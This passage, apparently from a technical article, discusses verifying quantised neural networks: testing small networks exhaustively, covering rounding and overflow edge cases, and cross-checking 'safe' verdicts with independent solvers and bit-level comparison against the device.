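A similar collection for quantised networks would be easier to build, because when a network has few inputs, we can find the right answer by trying every input. It could include ties, negative sums and values at the edge of the range, where the published models of rounding and overflow differ.

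For networks too large to test exhaustively, an engineer can check a "safe" verdict with a second tool that works differently. The software verification competition in which these tools take part penalises verdicts without a valid proof, but Manino and colleagues point out that the proof checkers are themselves software verifiers and can be wrong. A bit-vector solver and an integer-programming solver share little code, so the same programming error is unlikely to affect both. They would still agree on a wrong answer if both formulas described the device's rounding incorrectly. To catch such an error, the engineer can run the device on many inputs and compare its outputs, bit by bit, with the model's.
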